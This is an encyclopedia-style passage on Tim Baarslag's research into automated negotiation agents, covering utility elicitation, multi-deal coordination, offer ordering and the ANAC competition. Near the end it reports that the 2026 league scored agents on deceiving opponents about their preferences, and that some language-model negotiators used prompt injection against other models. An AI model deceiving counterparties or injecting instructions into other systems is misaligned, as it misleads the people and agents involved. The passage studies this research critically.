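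People also find it hard to put numbers on deals, so Baarslag and several colleagues looked for questions that were easier to answer. With Dimitrios Tsimpoukis and others, he designed an agent that only needed to know which of two deals a user preferred. In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models* (2019), Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag turned users' rankings into estimates of utility with a margin of uncertainty. The negotiating agents competition added a challenge with incomplete preferences the same year. In *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (2024), Magra, Baarslag and Spreij looked for the questions that most reduce uncertainty about the user. This goal differs from getting the best deal, since an agent can learn a lot about preferences that don't affect its next offer.

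### Grants, a prize and a house

In 2017 the Dutch Research Council gave Baarslag a Veni, a three-year personal grant for recent PhDs, for a project called Representing Users in a Negotiation. The same year he won ERCIM's €5,000 Cor Baayen Young Researcher Award. According to CWI, the jury praised his international collaborations and his talent for seeing where mathematical tools could be useful.

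He also took a part-time post at Utrecht University, as an assistant and later an associate professor. His current home page lists the post but his current CWI profile does not, so it is unclear whether he still holds it.

Baarslag also used an algorithm of his own to buy a house. Mols (2018), in *Computers are starting to outperform the average human at negotiation*, reported that he paid only $1,500 more than the next-highest bidder had offered. If the seller simply took the highest bid, Baarslag could have saved at most about that much. But he would have lost the house if a rival had bid slightly more, and nobody knows what he would have bid without the algorithm, so we can't tell from this one purchase whether the algorithm worked well or he was lucky.

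### Why people rarely let agents negotiate for them

In 2017 Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us* why people hardly ever used autonomous negotiators in practice. Their co-authors included Gerding, Catholijn Jonker and Jonathan Gratch of the University of Southern California. They argued that such an agent must manage without help, be free to choose its own course, and work well with its user. Researchers had mostly developed these abilities separately. Programs that trade shares or bid on eBay run without help but follow simple rules. Competition agents choose their own strategies, but someone has to give them the preferences. Negotiation support systems work closely with people, who still make most of the decisions.

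To combine these abilities, Baarslag and colleagues first called for more accurate representation of users, which requires more than asking better questions. People also care about whether they lose face, whether the other side listens, and how the deal affects the relationship. Their preferences can reverse when someone describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. This is a problem for methods such as Pandora's rule, which assume that each deal has a fixed value the user can reveal.

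Agents also need a long-term perspective. A household that needs electricity tonight may have nothing to offer in return except money, but it could promise to return the energy later, which turns a dispute over one issue into a trade that may benefit both sides. In a 2020 paper, Baarslag, Shantanu Chakraborty and Kaisers used real data on demand, generation and storage to simulate households negotiating such energy loans. In the simulation, the loans made the system more efficient and fairer than when each household managed its own flexibility. But future needs are uncertain and preferences change, so an agent that relies on old answers may keep negotiating for things its user no longer wants.

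The third requirement is trust. Users will not hand over important decisions to an agent unless they understand what it might do. The researchers suggested that users set limits in advance and that the agent consult them at suitable moments. The agent should explain the possible consequences to its user, but it may still behave unpredictably towards the opponent, who could otherwise exploit it.

The same five authors named these three priorities again in a 2022 book chapter, *Self-sufficient, Self-directed, and Interdependent Negotiation Systems*, and repeated that people had rarely deployed truly autonomous negotiators.

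In both works they asked whether society should encourage the spread of such agents. In 2017 they broadly said yes, partly because many people avoid negotiating out of fear or lack of skill, which they linked to income inequality and social injustice. They also expected that energy grids and connected devices would need to make deals faster than people can. They thought agents were most promising in applications that benefit everyone involved, such as balancing supply and demand on the grid.

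But they also saw ethical problems. People may care less about fairness when someone else negotiates for them, and human lawyers may to some extent lie on behalf of their clients. Should an agent do the same? They proposed that users take responsibility for an agent's goals and the principles it follows. This is difficult if the user can't understand the agent's reasoning, which they admitted might happen, or if someone else designs the agent. In the 2022 privacy study, Baarslag and his co-authors warned that a company could use a negotiating agent it provides to customers to nudge them into giving up more data.

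## Research leader and professor, 2020 to 2026: many deals at once, deceptive agents and public views

Before 2020, Baarslag mostly studied one agent bargaining with one opponent, but businesses rarely buy that way. A builder, for example, needs cement, steel and sinks from different suppliers and has to settle all those deals at about the same time. In 2021 the Dutch Research Council gave him an €800,000 Vidi, a personal grant for experienced researchers, to study such cases. According to CWI, 78 of the 402 applicants received a Vidi that year.

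His project, COMBINE (Coordinating Multi-deal Bilateral Negotiations), allowed him to set up a research group, and he advertised posts for PhD students and postdocs. Tamara Florijn of CWI and Utrecht University wrote several of the project's papers, most of them with Baarslag and Pınar Yolum of Utrecht.

### Why several deals are harder than one

Baarslag (2024), in *Multi-deal Negotiation*, gave the example of a magazine publisher that buys yellow and red ink from suppliers in different countries. Suppose an issue will earn $1,000, but only if the publisher has both colours. One supplier offers the yellow ink for $400, and the publisher expects to pay another supplier $300 for the red. With both inks, the publisher makes $300. If it fails to get the red, it has spent $400 on ink it cannot use. It should therefore accept the yellow ink only if its chance of getting the red is above 57 per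 cent, which it has to estimate from a different negotiation.

Accepting the first deal also weakens the publisher's position in the second. Once it has paid for the yellow ink, it is better off paying $900 for the red than going without. A supplier who knows this can charge far more than $300. The publisher could protect itself by asking suppliers in both Italy and India for red ink, but if both agree, it will have twice the red ink it needs.

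Researchers had studied buyers who negotiate with many sellers, but the buyer usually needed only one deal or bargained only over price. Auctions can handle bundles of goods, but they need an auctioneer, and purchasing staff are used to dealing with suppliers privately. Game theorists tend to assume full information and perfect rationality, and Baarslag objected that these assumptions almost always leave nothing to negotiate.

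He also argued that businesses lose a lot of money because of this gap. In the paper's abstract he wrote that 95 per cent of European businesses still negotiate their purchases without help from computers. This figure has weak support, because the 95 per cent he later credited to Microsoft and Ernst & Young refers instead to procurement companies that could find valuable uses for AI.

### A team of negotiators

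Baarslag's solution gives the buyer a separate negotiating agent for each supplier and a coordinator above them. Each agent bargains for its part of the order and keeps reporting the deal it expects. The coordinator uses these reports to decide what to buy from whom, and changes the plan if a supplier drops out.

Baarslag had already built a test-bed for such teams, Bargaining Chips (2021), with Tijmen Elfrink, Faria Nassiri Mofakham, Thimjo Koça, Michael Kaisers and Reyhan Aydoğan. In Bargaining Chips, a buyer negotiates with several sellers at once, and researchers can compare negotiators and coordinators. The same year, Koça, Baarslag and Catholijn Jonker designed a team whose members consider the likely results of the other negotiations before accepting a deal. The members can be ordinary two-party agents, so designers can reuse existing ones.

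The coordinator needs a way to add deals together. For ink, Baarslag suggested adding the quantities, weighting the average unit price by quantity, and taking the later delivery date. Two litres at $10 each tomorrow and one litre at $16 in three days then count as three litres at $12 each in three days.

The buyer also has to divide the order among suppliers. If three suppliers can each deliver up to ten litres, in whole litres, there are 1,331 ways to buy from them. Baarslag pointed out that when only price and quantity matter, the buyer can buy as much as possible from the cheapest supplier first, then from the next cheapest. It then only has to choose the total, which leaves 31 possibilities. He did not yet have a similar shortcut for deals in which several issues depend on each other.

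Even a single negotiation can have too many possible deals to list, since 250 issues with ten possible values each give 10²⁵⁰ outcomes. An agent that wants a deal with a utility of about 0.7 must find one without checking them all. Koça, Jonker and Baarslag developed search methods that can do this on ordinary computers, and Koça and Baarslag extended them with Dave de Jonge. The methods can also find deals that exceed a given utility or are good for both sides. They handle the most common searches made by 87 per cent of the agents in ANAC between 2010 and 2021, so many existing agents could use them in much larger negotiations.

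Researchers still can't easily tell which approach to one-to-many negotiation works best. *A survey on one-to-many negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) found that studies were hard to compare because they used different protocols, terms and utility functions. The survey classified them by how the deals depend on each other. For example, a buyer who needs only the cheapest of three deals has a different problem from one who needs all three. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag suggested a general framework for utility functions and a shared set of test scenarios.

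Baarslag also led a partnership with Acumex, a Danish company with an online negotiation platform for trading in complex markets. In a 2021 CWI interview, *Have a computer negotiate for you*, he described how a construction company that wins a large contract negotiates with its suppliers by phone and keeps track in spreadsheets. He was helping Acumex find out whether algorithms could do this online. The work was still research in 2021, and he did not report any savings.

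### Which offers to make, and in what order

Each agent in a team still has to decide what to offer its own supplier. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2024) showed how to find the best series of offers for an agent with a reservation value.

For each possible deal, the agent knows its own utility u and estimates the probability a that the opponent will accept. If it makes k offers in order, its expected utility is:

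u₁a₁ + (1 − a₁)·u₂a₂ + … + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ)·rv

The last term is the probability that the opponent refuses every offer, multiplied by the reservation value rv.

Suppose the agent has three possible deals and time for two offers:

| Deal | Utility | Chance of acceptance | Expected utility as the only offer, if rv = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30% | 0.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 70% | 0.42 |
| C | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 |

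C is the best single offer and B is the second best, so it may seem that the agent should offer those two. But this is the worst of the three possible pairs:

| Plan | Expected utility if rv = 0 | Expected utility if rv = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.594 | 0.678 |
| A, then C | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| B, then C | 0.555 | 0.567 |

Without a fallback, the agent should try A first and then C. A will probably fail, but trying it risks little because the opponent is very likely to accept C afterwards. With a fallback worth 0.4, C is only slightly better than no deal, so the agent should offer B instead, despite the higher risk of failure.

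In every plan, the agent should make the more valuable offer first. If it started with C, the opponent would probably accept, and the agent would lose its chance at A. Offering C and then A is worth only 0.48 without a fallback.

With 1,000 possible deals and ten rounds, there are about 10³⁰ series of offers, too many to compare. Florijn and colleagues therefore used a greedy method called MIA-RVelous. The agent picks the best single offer, keeps adding whichever deal raises its expected utility most, then sorts its choices from most to least valuable. In the example without a fallback, it picks C first and then adds A. The researchers proved that this method always gives the best plan. For 1,000 deals and ten rounds, it takes on the order of ten million steps.

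The same reasoning solves the College Problem, which the economists Hector Chade and Lones Smith analysed in 2006. A student can apply to only a few colleges. She knows how much she would like each one and how likely it is to admit her, and she will attend the best one that admits her. If A, B and C are colleges and she has no other plans, she should apply to A and C, one ambitious choice and one safe one. The formula is the same because the student and the negotiator both end up with the most valuable option on their list that the other side agrees to, although the student hears from all the colleges before she decides and the negotiator gets one answer at a time.

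The method assumes that the acceptance probabilities stay fixed. A college's decision does not usually depend on where else the student applied, but an opponent's may depend on earlier offers. If the opponent learns that the agent starts high and then concedes, it may refuse A to wait for C, and the plan may no longer be the best one.

Reservation values also connect this work to COMBINE, because a buyer's fallback may be a deal with someone else. If the publisher has a 50 per cent chance of a deal worth 0.8 with another supplier, and would otherwise get nothing, its fallback is worth 0.4 on average. But that chance changes as the other talks proceed, and Florijn and colleagues left this case for future research.

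### The chair in Eindhoven

In the 2021 interview, Baarslag recalled that at age four he had wanted to become a professor of mathematics. He said that if he ever became a professor, it would be in AI. The part-time chair he took up at Eindhoven in June 2024, Mathematics of Cooperative AI, combines the two. According to CWI, he aims to connect the fields by developing a theory of how to make good joint decisions.

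He chose the same theme for his inaugural lecture, planned for 17 September 2026. CWI's announcement, *The Math of the Deal*, lists the College Problem, Pandora's rule and optimal stopping among the topics. These are methods for deciding what to offer, what to ask and when to accept. Baarslag argues that such models are essential for enabling AI to make understandable decisions, both with other AI and on people's behalf.

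In the two-offer example, the agent could show its user that it offers B instead of C because it values her fallback at 0.4. If she thinks the fallback is worth nothing, she can correct the number, and the agent will switch to C. A neural network trained on past negotiations might make the same offer without giving her a reason she could check.

But the explanation is only as good as the numbers it uses, and the acceptance probabilities may come from a statistical model the user cannot follow. An agent whose decisions are easy to understand may also be easy for an opponent to predict, a problem Baarslag and his co-authors raised in 2017.

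### ANAC after 2013

Baarslag remained an organiser of ANAC and now sits on its board. The organisers gradually expanded the competition beyond two programs bargaining over one deal. By 2018 they had added negotiations with people and repeated negotiations among several parties, and Baarslag and colleagues had published a paper on agents that negotiate in the board game Diplomacy. In 2022 the main league focused on learning from earlier negotiations, while entrants in another league had to run a factory in a simulated supply chain.

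In *Multi-deal Negotiation*, Baarslag proposed a league in which agents would have to make several deals. The following year, agents in the main league took turns being the central party, which negotiated with several others, and being one of those others. Agents from Rutgers University and the University of Tehran shared first place, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). An agent by Loes Peters of CWI qualified in second place but did not finish in the top three.

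The organisers had good reason to vary the task. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) discusses MiCRO, a strategy by de Jonge that uses no learning and no opponent model. MiCRO outperformed the strongest agents from four ANAC competitions by exploiting regularities in the scenarios. A high rank in those competitions is therefore weak evidence that an agent would do well in less regular negotiations. The same caution applies to Baarslag's experiments at Delft, where he also assumed that each party values every issue separately.

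### Rewarding agents for misleading each other

In 2026 the main league rewarded agents for misleading their opponents. Peters organised it with the board. In February, *The 17th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Baarslag, 2026) invited researchers to build agents that "negotiate and deceive". Baarslag changed this to "negotiate and conceal" in the final call in May, but the scoring still depended on how well agents misled each other.

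The rules, ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026), include an example in which Anna and Bart divide a basket of apples, bananas and cherries. Anna likes cherries best and bananas least, and Bart's preferences are the reverse. If they negotiate honestly, Anna may get the cherries, Bart the bananas, and each half the apples. But if Anna knows what Bart wants, she can pretend that bananas are her favourite too. She then gives up the bananas and asks for all the apples and cherries in return, and Bart thinks he has won the fruit they both wanted most.

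The agents themselves cannot talk. They only exchange offers, for a fixed number of rounds, so they have to mislead each other through what they ask for. Each agent's score has two parts. The first is its advantage from the deal, measured from 0 for a deal no better than its reservation value to 1 for its best possible deal. The second is a share of one extra point, which depends on how well each agent has worked out the other's preferences. At the end, the organisers compare each agent's estimate of how its opponent ranks the possible deals with the opponent's true ranking, and give the estimate an accuracy between 0 and 1. Agent A's score is:

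advantage of A + accuracy of A / (accuracy of A + accuracy of B)

Suppose Anna's agent correctly judges which of two deals Bart prefers for 80 per cent of all pairs, and Bart's agent correctly judges Anna's preference for 40 per cent. Anna's agent is twice as accurate, so it gets two-thirds of the extra point and Bart's gets one-third. If her deal also gives her an advantage of 0.5, her total is about 1.17.

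At Delft, Baarslag had found that the choice of opponent model had little effect on an agent's results. Under the 2026 rules, the model affects the score directly, and an agent without one gets no share of the extra point. An agent can also earn a larger share without misleading anyone, by being better at estimating preferences. A random guess has an accuracy of about 0.5 on average, so Bart's 0.4 suggests that Anna's agent has misled him. The total score mixes deception with skill at reading the opponent, so researchers would have to look at these accuracies separately to find the best deceivers.

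The contest also leaves out some of the drawbacks of deception. Agents meet the same opponents several times but are not allowed to save anything between negotiations, so a deceptive agent never gets a bad reputation. The two agents also share the same extra point however much they deceive each other. If both hide what they want, they may miss a deal that would have been better for both.

ANAC announced the winners in Bremen on 20 August 2026. The season's leaderboard is separate from the final standings. ChangAgent led it with 5,154 points, ahead of AgentNexus_2.0 with 5,092, according to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026). The organisers' default agent had 1,245.

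### Agents that negotiate in words

ANAC 2026 also had a league in which agents negotiated with people and could add free text to their offers. ANAC (2026) plans another league for 2027, in which an agent and a person team up against a third party.

Researchers who test language models as negotiators have borrowed some of these methods. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a tournament like ANAC, but its 253 participants wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini instead of programming a strategy. In about 120,000 negotiations, friendlier agents reached more deals but gained less from each. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models against a simulated opponent whose hidden preferences the researchers knew, as in Genius. The strongest models almost always made a deal when one was possible, but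 differed in how much they gained and how well they judged the opponent. In *PieArena* (2026), GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business students. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues moved further from ANAC by simulating a freight market in which an agent could lose an agreed deal to a rival. Nine language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional agents and won none, but the models were fairly small, with at most 72 billion parameters. Language also allows tactics that are impossible when agents only exchange offers. In the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues, some agents used prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the other model in a message.

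### What Baarslag has said about AI in public

In April 2020 Baarslag joined The Young Academy, a group of fifty researchers who serve five-year terms within the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. He wanted to promote open science and public support for new technologies, according to CWI's *Tim Baarslag joins The Young Academy*.

In the 2021 interview with CWI, he returned to a suggestion he had made at the time of the long talks that produced Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte's third government, that a computer could speed up such talks. Politicians tend to settle one subject before starting the next, so they miss possible trades. A computer could search the combinations and suggest agreements that might interest everyone. But he said it could only advise on fundamental social and ethical questions, and people had to decide them.

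That line is hard to draw. Baarslag said the computer would need information such as how much a party cares about defence compared with education. He was confident that it could learn such preferences, sometimes with fewer than twenty questions. But a party may not have settled its priorities before the talks begin, and setting them is a political decision.

He also said that algorithms were not ready for coalition talks, because most of the theory was about two parties and Dutch coalitions almost always need more. COMBINE does not fully solve this, because a buyer makes a separate deal with each supplier, while all the parties in a coalition have to accept the same agreement. He expected agents to eventually handle simpler matters alone. For example, an agent might negotiate someone's salary and days off with a future employer and come back with a proposed contract.

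Baarslag criticised scientists for painting too rosy a picture of new technology and having poor answers when journalists, citizens or governments ask about its harms, such as discrimination by algorithms, job losses and fake news. He wanted scientists to think about such problems in advance and help solve them. He said anyone who creates a negotiation algorithm should also consider how it affects people without access to it, and what happens if everyone uses it.

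He did not answer either question in the interview. ANAC makes the code of submitted agents available, so programmers can use them. An ordinary employee would still need someone to turn that code into a product, which her employer can more easily afford.
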